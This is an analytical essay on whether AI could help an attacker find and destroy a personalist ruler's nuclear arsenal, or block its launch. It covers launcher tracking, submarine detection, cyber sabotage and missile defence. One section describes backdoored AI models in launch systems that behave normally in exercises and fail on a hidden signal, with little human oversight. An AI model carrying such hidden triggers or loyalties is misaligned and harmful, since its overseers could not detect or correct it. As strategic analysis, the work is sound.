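A missile from a distant silo or submarine takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, so the launcher may have left by then. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour and was last seen 30 minutes before the warheads land could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that sighting, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each nuclear warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, covering that area takes about 44 warheads, ignoring gaps and overlaps. If the launcher has to stay on a single road, seven are enough. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate several to a dozen warheads for a launcher on one road, and at least several dozen for one that can use many roads or drive across country.

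If destroying each launcher took 44 warheads, destroying sixty would take 2,640, more than the United States has deployed. The strikes would cover an area equal to more than half of North Korea. Only a desperate attacker would consider this, and the fallout would harm South Korea and China.

Fresher information greatly reduces the number of warheads needed. If the last sighting is only 10 minutes old, the area shrinks to 140 square kilometres and the attacker needs five warheads rather than 44. Cutting the time to a third cuts the area to a ninth, because the area is proportional to the square of the distance travelled.

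An attacker could also send new coordinates to a missile in flight. Fetter and Sankaran say the United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles, for fear that an enemy might jam the signal or divert the warhead. Current ballistic warheads cannot manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about 10 minutes after launch. Drones already circling nearby could strike with conventional weapons within a minute or two, but would first have to survive the ruler's air defences.

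### What AI adds

AI can help with nearly every step between the first image and the strike. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says American satellites, aircraft and listening stations probably collect more data than human analysts can examine. Software can examine all of it. States parade their launchers in public, so there are plenty of pictures to train software to recognize them.

The software has to be extremely accurate because launchers are rare. Suppose a country has 60 launchers and 100,000 other lorries, and the software spots 99 percent of the launchers but mistakes 1 percent of the other lorries for launchers. It will find about 59 launchers and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 6 percent of its alarms will be correct.

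Combining different kinds of evidence helps a great deal. A launcher may show up on radar, send a radio message and come from a road that leads to a known base. If two sensors each mistake one lorry in 100 for a launcher, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will make that mistake about only one lorry in 10,000. Requiring both to agree would cut the 1,000 false alarms to 10, but would miss one more real launcher. The mistakes may well be related, though, because a decoy with the right shape and the right radio would fool both sensors.

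AI could also learn where launchers usually go. Drivers have favourite routes and hiding places, heavy vehicles cannot cross weak bridges, and a missile crew may prefer flat ground near a tunnel. If a prediction correctly ruled out 90 percent of the 1,260 square kilometres in the earlier example, the attacker would need about four or five warheads instead of 44, even with the same missiles and satellites. This kind of prediction may be AI's largest contribution, and Winter-Levy thinks it might shrink the area an attacker has to strike by orders of magnitude.

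An AI system for finding launchers would learn mostly from peacetime behaviour, which the ruler can change when war threatens. Parade photographs, for example, do not show what a launcher looks like under a net in the rain. Researchers have also made image-recognition software overlook cars by placing printed patterns on or around them. An attacker could prepare in part by building copies of the launchers and photographing them under many kinds of camouflage, but would still have to guess which tricks the ruler had saved for a real war.

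### Nets, decoys and faster driving

*Hide and Seek*, the nuclear scientist Thomas MacDonald's 2021 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contains the most detailed modelling of how the hider might respond. He simulated groups of radar satellites, the launchers they were meant to track, and nuclear attacks on both an equal and a weaker opponent. Tracking took at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, and the whole system cost a few hundred billion dollars. Countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat it.

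Watching launchers has since become cheaper, and AI may make it cheaper still. But MacDonald's countermeasures do not depend on the satellites being expensive.

Netting hides a launcher's position along a road. Wire mesh reflects much of a radar's signal if its holes are smaller than the radar's wavelength, which is about 3 centimetres on many imaging satellites, so the attacker can see the netting but not what is under it. If a launcher could be anywhere along 50 kilometres of covered road, and each warhead can destroy a launcher anywhere along 6 kilometres of it, the attacker needs eight or nine warheads for that one launcher.

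If the ruler built five convincing decoys for each of 60 launchers, an attacker would have to follow and destroy 360 vehicles. The ruler could also disguise the launchers as ordinary lorries. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 1980s Soviet project to build an intercontinental missile and launcher that looked from outside like a common articulated lorry. Hundreds of thousands of real ones used Soviet roads, and no one could have told them apart in even the sharpest satellite picture.

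An even simpler defence is to drive faster. At 60 kilometres an hour instead of 40, the launcher in the earlier example could be anywhere in 2,830 square kilometres, and the attacker would need 100 warheads instead of 44. Crews can also wait for a gap in satellite coverage and then make a short dash to the next hiding place.

In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that other researchers have underestimated the hider's options because they implicitly assume that the hider operates the launchers badly. If the hider is competent, his argument is stronger than Lieber and Press's. They show that the seeker's tools have improved greatly since 1991, but not who would win once the hider adapts.

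A personalist ruler may hide his arsenal badly, though, because his officers may be afraid to tell him that the camouflage does not work. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li doubted that American space radar could follow China's DF-31 missiles if China took fairly simple precautions. But he did not think even these missiles were guaranteed to survive, given how many warheads the United States could use.

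Automation could help this ruler hide his arsenal. Driverless launchers could keep moving day and night among thousands of driverless supply lorries of the same size. The factories that built his army could also build decoys.

But the ruler's need for personal control makes his weapons harder to hide. Human crews can wait in a tunnel with written orders, without transmitting anything. A ruler who trusts only machines that report to him has to exchange messages with them, and satellites can locate a radio transmitter by comparing the signals they receive. He could reduce this risk by using buried cables, lasers or very short transmissions. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that he could also run hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one fairly cheaply, with AI generating the false messages.

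### How many weapons would survive?

If an attacker destroys each weapon with probability *p*, independently of the others, it destroys all *n* weapons with probability *p*ⁿ. The table shows the expected number of survivors and, in brackets, the chance that none survive.

| Weapons | 95% chance of destroying each | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 (36%) | 0.2 (82%) | 0.02 (98%) |
| 60 | 3 (5%) | 0.6 (55%) | 0.06 (94%) |
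| 600 | 30 (almost 0%) | 6 (0.2%) | 0.6 (55%) |
| 4,000 | 200 (almost 0%) | 40 (almost 0%) | 4 (2%) |

North Korea has roughly 60 nuclear weapons. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one would have only about a 55 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.8 percent chance against each weapon.

A ruler with 60 warheads may have fewer than 60 targets for an attacker to destroy, however. If he has only 12 launchers, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one has a 54 percent chance of destroying them all, compared with 5 percent for 60 separate weapons. A launcher that survives can fire the missile it is carrying, but reloading takes time and requires more missiles, which the attacker may have bombed.

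North Korea seems instead to rely on numbers to protect its short-range missiles. In August 2024 it displayed 250 new launchers, several times its number of warheads. An attacker who cannot tell which launchers carry nuclear weapons has to attack them all.

Mistakes that affect many weapons at once change the results more. Suppose an attacker is trying to destroy 60 weapons. There is a 90 percent chance that its tracking works as intended, in which case it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon. There is a 10 percent chance that the ruler has a trick nobody anticipated, such as a disguise the software cannot recognise, in which case the attacker destroys only half of them. On average, each weapon has a 94 percent chance of being destroyed. If the weapons' fates were independent, the attacker would have only about a 3 percent chance of destroying all 60. Because the same trick would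 protect many weapons at once, the chance is instead 49 percent.

The shared mistake makes complete success more likely for the same average because it concentrates the failures in a few very bad outcomes. If the trick exists, the attacker faces about 30 surviving warheads instead of three or four. Better tracking of the launchers it recognises would not remove this danger. Even if the attacker destroyed every weapon whenever the system worked, its chance of complete success would remain 90 percent until it dealt with the trick.

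The defender can also make the same mistake with every launcher. If one computer program chooses all the hiding places, an enemy who steals or works out its rule may find every launcher. A human crew that ignored its instructions and parked somewhere else would break the pattern.

### Finding a submarine

A submarine has far more space to hide in than a lorry does, and radar is almost useless for finding it because seawater blocks radio waves. Sound travels much better through water, so hunters usually rely on passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller without sending out a signal. Low-frequency sounds can travel a long way, but the sea bends and scatters them, and hunters have to pick out the submarine from the noise of waves, animals and ships. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that, according to Winter-Levy, they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

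AI may be able to pick out faint sounds that a human operator or older software would miss. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar offers a real, though incremental, improvement in detection. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive today.

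Pimpale is more optimistic about the hunters' chances. He proposes using radar satellites to look for the wakes submarines leave on the surface, together with satellites carrying lidar, which measures reflected pulses of laser light, to look for the submarines themselves, even stationary ones. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found.

The radar part of this plan looks weak. Fetter and Sankaran say that a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. When the radar scans a large area, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, and a missile submarine's crew has good reason to go slowly and stay deep.

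Lidar does not depend on the submarine's speed, but water absorbs light. Pimpale says lidar at certain frequencies can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. In very clear ocean water, blue light might lose about 2.5 percent of its strength per metre. A pulse that travels 200 metres down and 200 metres back would return with at most 1/25,000 of its original strength, before counting the light that scatters away. In murkier coastal water that absorbs 10 percent per metre, the same loss occurs at a depth of only about 50 metres. Clouds block the pulse, so a submarine would often have time to move before the next clear view.

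Underwater drones are the most plausible part of Pimpale's plan, and he agrees that only drones could follow a submarine consistently. Winter-Levy notes that most have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves. AI-assisted research might reduce these engineering problems. The number of drones needed is a bigger obstacle, and it depends mainly on how noisy the submarine is.

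| Distance at which a drone can hear the submarine | Drones to cover 1 million square kilometres | Drones to cover 50,000 square kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 12,700 | 640 |
| 10 km | 3,200 | 160 |
| 50 km | 130 | 7 |

These distances are only illustrative, and the calculation ignores overlaps. It shows why a modest improvement in sonar could matter, since doubling the range cuts the number of drones needed by three-quarters. It also shows how much easier it is to watch a noisy submarine near its own coast than a quiet one in the open ocean.

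Stefanick (2025) studied Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines in *Undersea nuclear forces*. He points out that better sensors, underwater drones and communications can protect a submarine as well as threaten it. A country can place sensors in its own waters and use drones to detect enemy submarines trying to follow its own. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least the next 20 years.

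That forecast is less reassuring if AI greatly speeds up research. If undersea sensing advanced ten times as fast, 20 years' worth of progress would take two. Progress would probably be slower than that, because designers would still have to build the sensors and test them at sea. But a submarine built today is meant to serve for decades, and its owner cannot easily make the hull quieter after launching it.

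### A few noisy boats

Forecasts about Chinese, Russian and American submarines do not apply to a dictator's first submarine, because his engineers would have little experience of building quiet reactors and propellers. A foreign submarine could also wait outside his harbour and follow the new boat from the day it first sailed.

The United States has done this to a much stronger opponent. Winter-Levy says that the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Lieber and Press say that at times the navy followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. The Soviet Union eventually built quieter boats and kept more of them near home.

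North Korea has a similar geographic problem. Its main missile-submarine yard, at Sinpo, faces the Sea of Japan, which opens to the Pacific only through a few straits. Keeping the submarine close to home would avoid the straits, but North Korea would have to keep enemy submarines and aircraft away. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018), even China needs substantial conventional forces to protect its missile submarines in coastal waters. A ruler with automated factories might use underwater drones for this, though a busy escort could reveal the submarine's approximate location.

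Fleet size matters for the same reason as it does on land. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each submarine at sea, it has a 35 percent chance of destroying a whole fleet of ten. If there is only one submarine, the attacker can also wait until it returns to port.

### Small countries and inherited arsenals

An inherited arsenal of thousands of warheads is much harder to destroy than a new one of 20 or 60, but the difference in the number of targets is smaller than the difference in warheads. Large nuclear powers put several warheads on one missile and many missiles on one submarine, and in peacetime they keep some weapons in storage and many submarines in port. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack on a large power mainly requires destroying known sites very quickly and finding a handful of submarines.

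But missing even one of those submarines would be a disaster for the attacker, since each can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If the United States had eight missile submarines at sea and an enemy had a 95 percent chance of destroying each, the enemy would have a 34 percent chance of missing at least one. An attacker who misses one of North Korea's launchers may face only one warhead.

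A small country also has less land and fewer roads on which to hide launchers. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats the survival of even American mobile launchers as uncertain when Chinese sensors are searching for them in that region. Those launchers carry conventional missiles, but launchers carrying nuclear missiles would be just as visible. If the country's neighbours are hostile, their aircraft can look into it from outside its borders and their missiles can arrive within minutes.

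Mountains offset some of these disadvantages. They block the view from aircraft flying along the border, cast shadows in radar images and provide rock for tunnels. North Korea has many mountains, and its ruler has had decades to dig. A dictator in a small, flat country would need more decoys, more launchers or a powerful ally to be as safe.

The target's neighbours can also restrain the attacker. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a ballistic missile fired from the continental United States at North Korea would have to pass over Russia, whose radar operators could not immediately be sure where it was going. The United States could avoid this by firing from submarines, but it would still have to explode nuclear weapons close to China if North Korea kept some of its launchers near the Chinese border.

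## Could AI help an attacker block the launch order or shoot down the missiles?

An attacker that misses a few of the ruler's weapons can still escape retaliation if it blocks the launch order or shoots down the missiles. AI would probably help with both. But a cyberattack is more likely to delay an order than to block it permanently, and missile defences are far better at stopping two or three surviving missiles than a whole arsenal.

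### From warning to launch

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites or radars detect an attack | They miss it, or report one that is not happening |
| Decision | The ruler learns of the attack and chooses a response | He is dead, out of reach or misinformed |
| Authentication | Crews or machines confirm that the order is genuine | They reject a real order or accept a false one |
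| Transmission | The order reaches the launchers | Cables, radios or relay stations stop working |
| Firing | The missile unlocks and launches | The crew refuses, or the equipment breaks down |

A ruler who waits for the first explosions before launching does not need early warning of an attack, and he has more time. Shanahan notes that a leader who launches on warning may have only minutes to decide, while in other cases a leader may have days or weeks.

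States build backups because one failed step can stop a launch. In October 2010 a hardware fault at an American base in Wyoming cut launch officers off from 50 missiles for about 45 minutes. The air force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft. If each of the five steps works 95 percent of the time, the whole sequence works only 77 percent of the time. Giving every step an equally reliable backup raises that to about 99 percent.

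Backup channels help much less if they share a weakness. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of cutting each of four channels between the ruler and his missiles. If the channels have nothing in common, the chance of cutting all four is 41 percent. If they all run the same software, one flaw may let the attacker cut all of them, and the chance is close to 80 percent.

Some backups are nearly impossible to destroy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani mentions command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, and flying command posts, which ground radar cannot detect beyond the horizon. A small country can dig a deep bunker, but its aircraft might not survive the first hours of a war. It probably also has few satellites, so it would depend mostly on buried cables and radio.

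### What AI can do to software

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic, citing a leap in the hacking ability of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, restricted access to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

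Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, even with such a model. He expects AI to find flaws that could confuse or delay the system, or make its owner trust it less.

A model that can break into a web browser may be little help against a nuclear network. Anyone can get a copy of the browser and let an AI attack it thousands of times, but an attacker would have to steal the nuclear software or guess how it works before practicing on it. The network may have no connection to the internet, and some of its parts may be too old or too simple to hack. Part of the American system for sending orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, and a telephone line that runs straight to a bunker has no software to hack.

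This protection is weakening as states modernise. In *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) explains that many parts of the command system began as analogue equipment and are only now becoming digital. Digital systems are faster and easier to connect, but they add weaknesses in software and in the supply of components.

Keeping a system off the internet does not fully protect it either. Around 2009, a computer worm later named Stuxnet got into the offline control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. The United States and Israel reportedly built the worm and tested it on centrifuges of the same type, including some that Gaddafi had handed over. Iran replaced the broken machines within months.

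An attacker planning a disarming first strike needs the sabotage to succeed in the same half-hour as the bombing, whereas Stuxnet's makers could wait for it to work. Winter-Levy adds that such an attacker would probably need lasting access to the network beforehand, and that the victim might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of a war. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real target, so it would have to build a model of a secret network from whatever it knows. AI could help build the model faster, but it could not supply facts about equipment that no spy has seen.

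Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might at least delay a launch while the rest of the strike proceeds. How much this helps the attacker depends on the ruler's weapons. An hour's delay could be enough to destroy missiles in silos, because the attacker knows where they are, but a launcher hidden in a tunnel could still fire the next day.

The reported American campaign against North Korea's missile tests is the closest thing to a trial of sabotage against a nuclear state. In 2016, two years after the campaign intensified, North Korea launched its Musudan missile eight times and failed seven times. The failures are suspicious, but the missile's difficult design, which North Korea had never flown before, could also explain them. If such a missile failed 70 percent of the time without interference, eight launches would produce at least seven failures about 26 percent of the time. Many of the country's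 older missiles flew normally in the same period.

North Korea then changed to a different engine and within a year had tested missiles able to reach the United States. Even if sabotage caused every Musudan failure, it did not stop the programme for long. A test is also easier to interfere with than a wartime launch, since engineers prepare a test over days or weeks and may use parts that a foreign agency has had years to tamper with.

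### Software in place of officers

A ruler who replaces his launch officers with software no longer has to fear that they will refuse an order, but an attacker could instead compromise the computers, the companies that supply them, their updates or the AI models that run on them.

Vu warns that even a minor attack on the power supply of North Korea's data centres could lead to nuclear war if the regime thought it was about to lose its missiles. This danger may be smaller than he suggests, at least for the launch itself. Training a large model takes a data centre, but a finished model for one narrow task can run on a computer inside the launcher. Bombing the data centre would then stop the ruler from improving his software, but he could still fire his missiles.

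Suppliers are harder to do without, because very few countries can make advanced chips. Most rulers would have to buy them, perhaps through smugglers. Simple devices can be tampered with too. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, gave its members pagers because Israel could track their mobile phones. Israel had secretly made the pagers and put explosives in them, and in September 2024 it set off thousands at once.

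A ruler's software is vulnerable whether or not he updates it. If he never does, old flaws remain while other countries' AI gets better at exploiting them, but each new version gives attackers a way in, even if someone carries it by hand to an isolated computer. Officers need retraining too, but nobody can change their loyalties overnight.

A corrupted model may be harder to detect than a disloyal officer. It can work perfectly in every exercise and fail only when it receives a particular signal. Davidson and colleagues worry about hidden loyalties of this kind. A one-person regime would have very few people to notice a failure, and Shanahan warns that errors from a flawed or manipulated model could spread through connected systems, especially where there is little human oversight.

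Copies of a program also fail together. Suppose 60 missile crews decide independently whether to obey the order to launch, and each has a 50 percent chance of obeying. About 30 would fire, and the chance that none does is practically zero. Real crews are less independent, since a rumour that the ruler is dead could persuade them all not to fire. If one program with a 95 percent chance of working controls all 60 launchers, the average rises to 57 launches, but there is a 5 percent chance that no missile is launched. An enemy that had secretly planted a fault in the program would think the chance of a launch much lower than 95 percent, and the ruler would not know that his threat had stopped working.

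### Can he keep the nuclear part simple?

The ruler could keep his nuclear weapons entirely separate from his automated army, so that an enemy that took over every robot in the country would still have no electronic route to the missiles. Sending a launch order takes very little computing. It requires only a few radios, some cables and a device that checks a code, all of which engineers could build from old components that contain no AI.

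Keeping the launch order simple is a good answer to the danger that hackers will block it, but simplicity works less well for the systems around the order. Driverless launchers need maps, navigation and software that recognises obstacles. A system that launches on warning has to interpret what its sensors detect. If the ruler keeps these jobs simple too, he needs people to do them and must again trust drivers and radar crews.

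The ruler would also depend on complex systems to see the outside world. Shanahan points out that AI used in intelligence and surveillance can shape a nuclear decision without the decision-maker knowing it. He expects adversaries to try to mislead leaders, for example with fake recordings of senior officials. An attacker might persuade the ruler that an approaching strike was an exercise. But it might also accidentally frighten him into launching, which is a reason for attackers to leave his warning systems alone. A sole ruler who relied on machines might have no colleague he could call to check whether a report was true, as someone in most governments could.

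Separate networks do not keep an army away from the missiles. If robots guard the tunnels, a foreign agency that takes control of them can send them inside. The ruler could post a small human guard with rifles, mines and thick doors, but these guards might have to hold off his own army. He could also make his weapons fire automatically if he lost contact with them, but this would risk a mistaken launch.

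A separate nuclear system is still the ruler's best choice, and it is probably enough to defeat a purely digital attack on the launch order. But with a separate system he would still need some trusted people, and automation was supposed to eliminate that need.

### Hitting a missile in flight

A long-range missile's flight has three stages, and a defence can attack in any of them.

| Stage | Time available | Advantage for the defence | Main difficulty |
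|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engine burns | About 3 to 5 minutes | The flame is easy to see, and the missile has not yet released any decoys | An interceptor must already be close to the launch site |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | About 20 minutes | There may be time for several shots | Decoys |
| Terminal, falling through the air | About a minute | Air slows light decoys more than the warhead | Each battery protects only a small area |

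Missiles launched from a small country with a coastline are easier to attack in the boost stage than those of Russia or China, whose launchers can be thousands of kilometres inland. In 2017 the physicists Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol proposed keeping drones armed with interceptors in the air off North Korea. The drones would need to survive there, and their interceptors would have less time to reach the country's newer solid-fuel missiles, which burn out faster.

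Current American defences against long-range missiles rely on intercepting them in the midcourse stage of flight. Testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described these defences as a single layer of ground-based interceptors that is limited and becoming less effective as threats improve. The United States has 44 of these interceptors, in Alaska and California.

The interceptors have hit the target in a little over half of roughly 20 tests since 1999, and some of those tests were easier than a war would be. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* notes that in the first successful test, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to its target. Later tests were more demanding. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Tests GMD Ability to Engage More Rapidly* describes one in December 2023 that showed an upgraded interceptor could engage a missile sooner.

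Firing several interceptors at each missile raises the chance of stopping it. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting, four have a 96 percent chance of at least one hit. At four per missile, 44 interceptors could engage 11 missiles, with a 63 percent chance of stopping them all.

This calculation fails if the missiles carry decoys. Space has no air to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If each missile released nine convincing decoys along with its warhead, those 44 interceptors would run out after 11 objects, one more than a single missile releases. The defence has to tell the warhead from the balloons, perhaps by how they wobble or cool, but the other side can design the balloons to hide the difference.

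*No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (Breaking Defense, 2022) reported that physicists had found no American system effective against realistic long-range missile threats after some $350 billion of spending. The Missile Defense Agency disagreed, citing recent test successes and a favourable report from the Pentagon's own testers. The American Physical Society returned to the subject in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), which examined attacks by one and by ten North Korean missiles, according to VCDNP's *Strategic Missile Defence*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* summarises the study's conclusion that the present midcourse system should not be expected, within 15 years, to protect reliably against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles.

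The physicists have the stronger argument about decoys, because hitting a known target is weak evidence that a defense can pick out a hidden one. It is unclear whether North Korea has good decoys, since it has never publicly shown that it can make them work.

AI could help a defence predict a missile's path and compare data from several sensors to pick out the warhead. Winter-Levy thinks it might also lead to lighter and more agile interceptors. But software that recognises decoys has to learn from examples, and the ruler can keep his best decoys out of every test. He could even put misleading objects on test flights that he knows American sensors will track.

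### Golden Dome and its price

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, now called Golden Dome. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, has prioritised defending against small attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing defences. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve companies had passed ground tests for a space-based interceptor by August, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

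Defense One (2026) reported that an improved ground-based interceptor had also fallen behind schedule, by 18 months, and that Lockheed Martin, which is building it, aimed to have it in service by 2030.

Congress has not yet funded Golden Dome for 2027. The Pentagon requested nearly all of that year's $17.5 billion through a special budget bill that may never pass. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a Republican-led committee cut the request and criticised this way of funding it. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026) reports that the White House asked for $5 billion in a stopgap bill instead on 23 November.

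Estimates of the total cost differ about twentyfold, mostly because they cover different systems. Guetlein says his system will cost $185 billion over ten years, but he has kept most of the design secret. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* (Harrison, 2025) estimates that six possible systems would cost between $252 billion and $3.6 trillion over the same period.

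Winter-Levy's figure of about $3.5 trillion for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles is probably a mistake. He gives no source, and the nearest published estimate, Harrison's $3.6 trillion, covers defences against every kind of aerial attack, including salvos of hundreds of missiles. The CBO's estimate of $1.2 trillion is a better guide. David Mosher, its director of national security analysis, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* that his team had in mind a relatively large North Korean attack or a modest Russian or Chinese one. Harrison thinks a mainly ground-based defence against long-range missiles might cost $406 billion.

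Most of the CBO's total would go to 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, they could engage only ten missiles launched at about the same time. Few of the satellites would be near North Korea at any moment, and each would need replacing after about five years.

Harrison estimates that intercepting a salvo would take about 1,000 satellites for every missile in it. Fast-burning missiles would require more, because each interceptor has less time to reach them and so covers a smaller area.

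These ratios are a problem for Pimpale's argument that AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. He expects AI to cut the cost of designing and producing military hardware by about a factor of ten, and imagines $100,000 interceptors facing $1 million missiles. But if stopping one more missile takes 1,000 interceptors in orbit, they would cost $100 million, a hundred times as much as the missile. At his prices, defence would be cheaper only with ground-based interceptors. Harrison says two to four of these are enough for each missile, which would cost at most $400,000, though decoys would raise the number needed.

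Guetlein objects that the CBO estimated the cost of older technology for a different task, and says his system will use AI and other advances. He may be right about some of the savings, but outsiders cannot check, and cheaper electronics would not change how satellites orbit.

### A shield behind a first strike

Missile defence is much more useful to a country that attacks first. A defence that can intercept ten missiles would do little against a salvo of 60, but it might be enough if bombing had already destroyed all but three.

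Suppose the ruler has 60 weapons, 5 percent survive a first strike and defences stop 80 percent of the survivors. Each weapon then has a 1 percent chance of arriving:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

The chance that none of the 60 arrives is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. It would be 5 percent with the first strike alone and about one in 650,000 with the defences alone.

| Weapons that survive the strike | No defence | Defence stops 50% | Stops 80% | Stops 95% |
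|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 0% | 0.2% | 9% | 55% |
| 5% | 5% | 22% | 55% | 86% |
| 1% | 55% | 74% | 89% | 97% |

*Chance that none of 60 weapons arrives, if each weapon's fate is independent.*

An attacker could lower its risk further by combining missile defense with a cyberattack. In the example, missile defense alone would still leave a 45 percent chance of losing at least one city. A cyberattack with an even chance of blocking every launch order would reduce that to about 23 percent. Few governments would take that risk unless they were desperate, but it is far smaller than the near-certainty of retaliation that the ruler had counted on.

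The surviving crews are more likely to overwhelm interceptors if they all fire at once, which is difficult if the attack has cut their communications. If their missiles arrive one at a time over several hours, the defence can try to intercept each one separately.

The 80 percent figure is too high if the surviving missiles carry good decoys. The layers may also fail together, because a ruler who has hidden his launchers well has probably worked hard on his decoys too. And the calculation assumes that the defences protect every possible target. Most of North Korea's missiles can reach only its neighbours, and those flying short, low paths may never come within range of interceptors designed to hit targets in space. South Korea and Japan have other defences, but they would have much less warning. Even an attacker with good defences at home could therefore be putting an ally's capital at risk.

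A defence that works well against ordinary missiles may be a poor one against nuclear weapons, because some still get through. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites claims that Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, stops about 80 to 90 percent of them. A country can withstand the rest when they carry ordinary explosives.

### Bombs that do not come by missile

The ruler could also avoid missile defences by delivering nuclear weapons in other ways. In his 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, Albert Einstein warned that an atomic bomb might be possible and suggested that one carried into a port by boat could destroy the port. Winter-Levy mentions underwater drones that a submarine could release near a harbour, and small nuclear devices that agents could smuggle into a country before a war. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands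 of miles. North Korea says it has tested an underwater nuclear drone called Haeil, though outsiders doubt that it works as described.

AI makes some of these methods more practical for a ruler without followers. A drone that can steer itself across an ocean needs no crew who might defect, and it does not have to stay in radio contact on the way. The Golden Dome plans do not cover such drones. The defender would need sonar, patrols and inspections around many ports, and could use AI to search shipping records and sonar recordings for anything unusual.

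Still, most rulers would find these weapons a poor substitute for missiles. A ship or drone may take days or weeks to arrive, which gives an attacker time to hunt for it. If the ruler keeps the weapons at home, a first strike can destroy them along with his other weapons. If he sends them abroad in peacetime, he risks an accident, a theft or a discovery that provokes the attack he wanted to prevent.

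A bomb already hidden in a foreign city avoids the delay, but it deters nobody until the ruler reveals that it exists, and then his enemies will start searching for it. He would also have to decide how it goes off. If it needs his signal, the attacker can try to block the signal. If an agent controls it, his survival depends on the loyalty of someone far away whom he cannot watch. If a machine controls it, a fault could destroy the city even though no one has attacked him.

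## Would an attacker trust such a capability, and could the ruler restore the threat in time?

A foreign leader who wanted to disarm the ruler would have to rely on an estimate that the attack would work, because the ruler might mistake a full rehearsal against the real weapons for the start of a war. The leader's doubts would protect the ruler for a while even if his enemies had the necessary technology. How long this protection lasted would depend on whether he could fix the weaknesses in his arsenal faster than AI helped his enemies find new ones.

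### A strike that nobody can rehearse

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagines someone telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president might not believe it, or might believe it but not be sure enough to attack. Winter-Levy points out that acting on the claim would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons.

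High confidence normally comes from a great deal of testing. To be 95 percent sure that something fails less than 1 percent of the time, an engineer needs about 300 tests in a row without a failure. An attacker can test its warheads, satellites and software separately, but it gets no tests of the whole strike. If the strike had 1,000 steps and all of them had to work, each could fail only once in 100,000 times for the whole to work 99 percent of the time. Showing that would take about 300,000 flawless tests of every step. (Backups make this less demanding, since an attacker can aim two warheads at one silo.)

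The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate an attack's chance of success when thousands of steps are uncertain and nobody can try them together. Better simulations would help only to a limited extent, because they depend on assumptions about the ruler's forces, and the ruler has strong reasons to mislead attackers about them.

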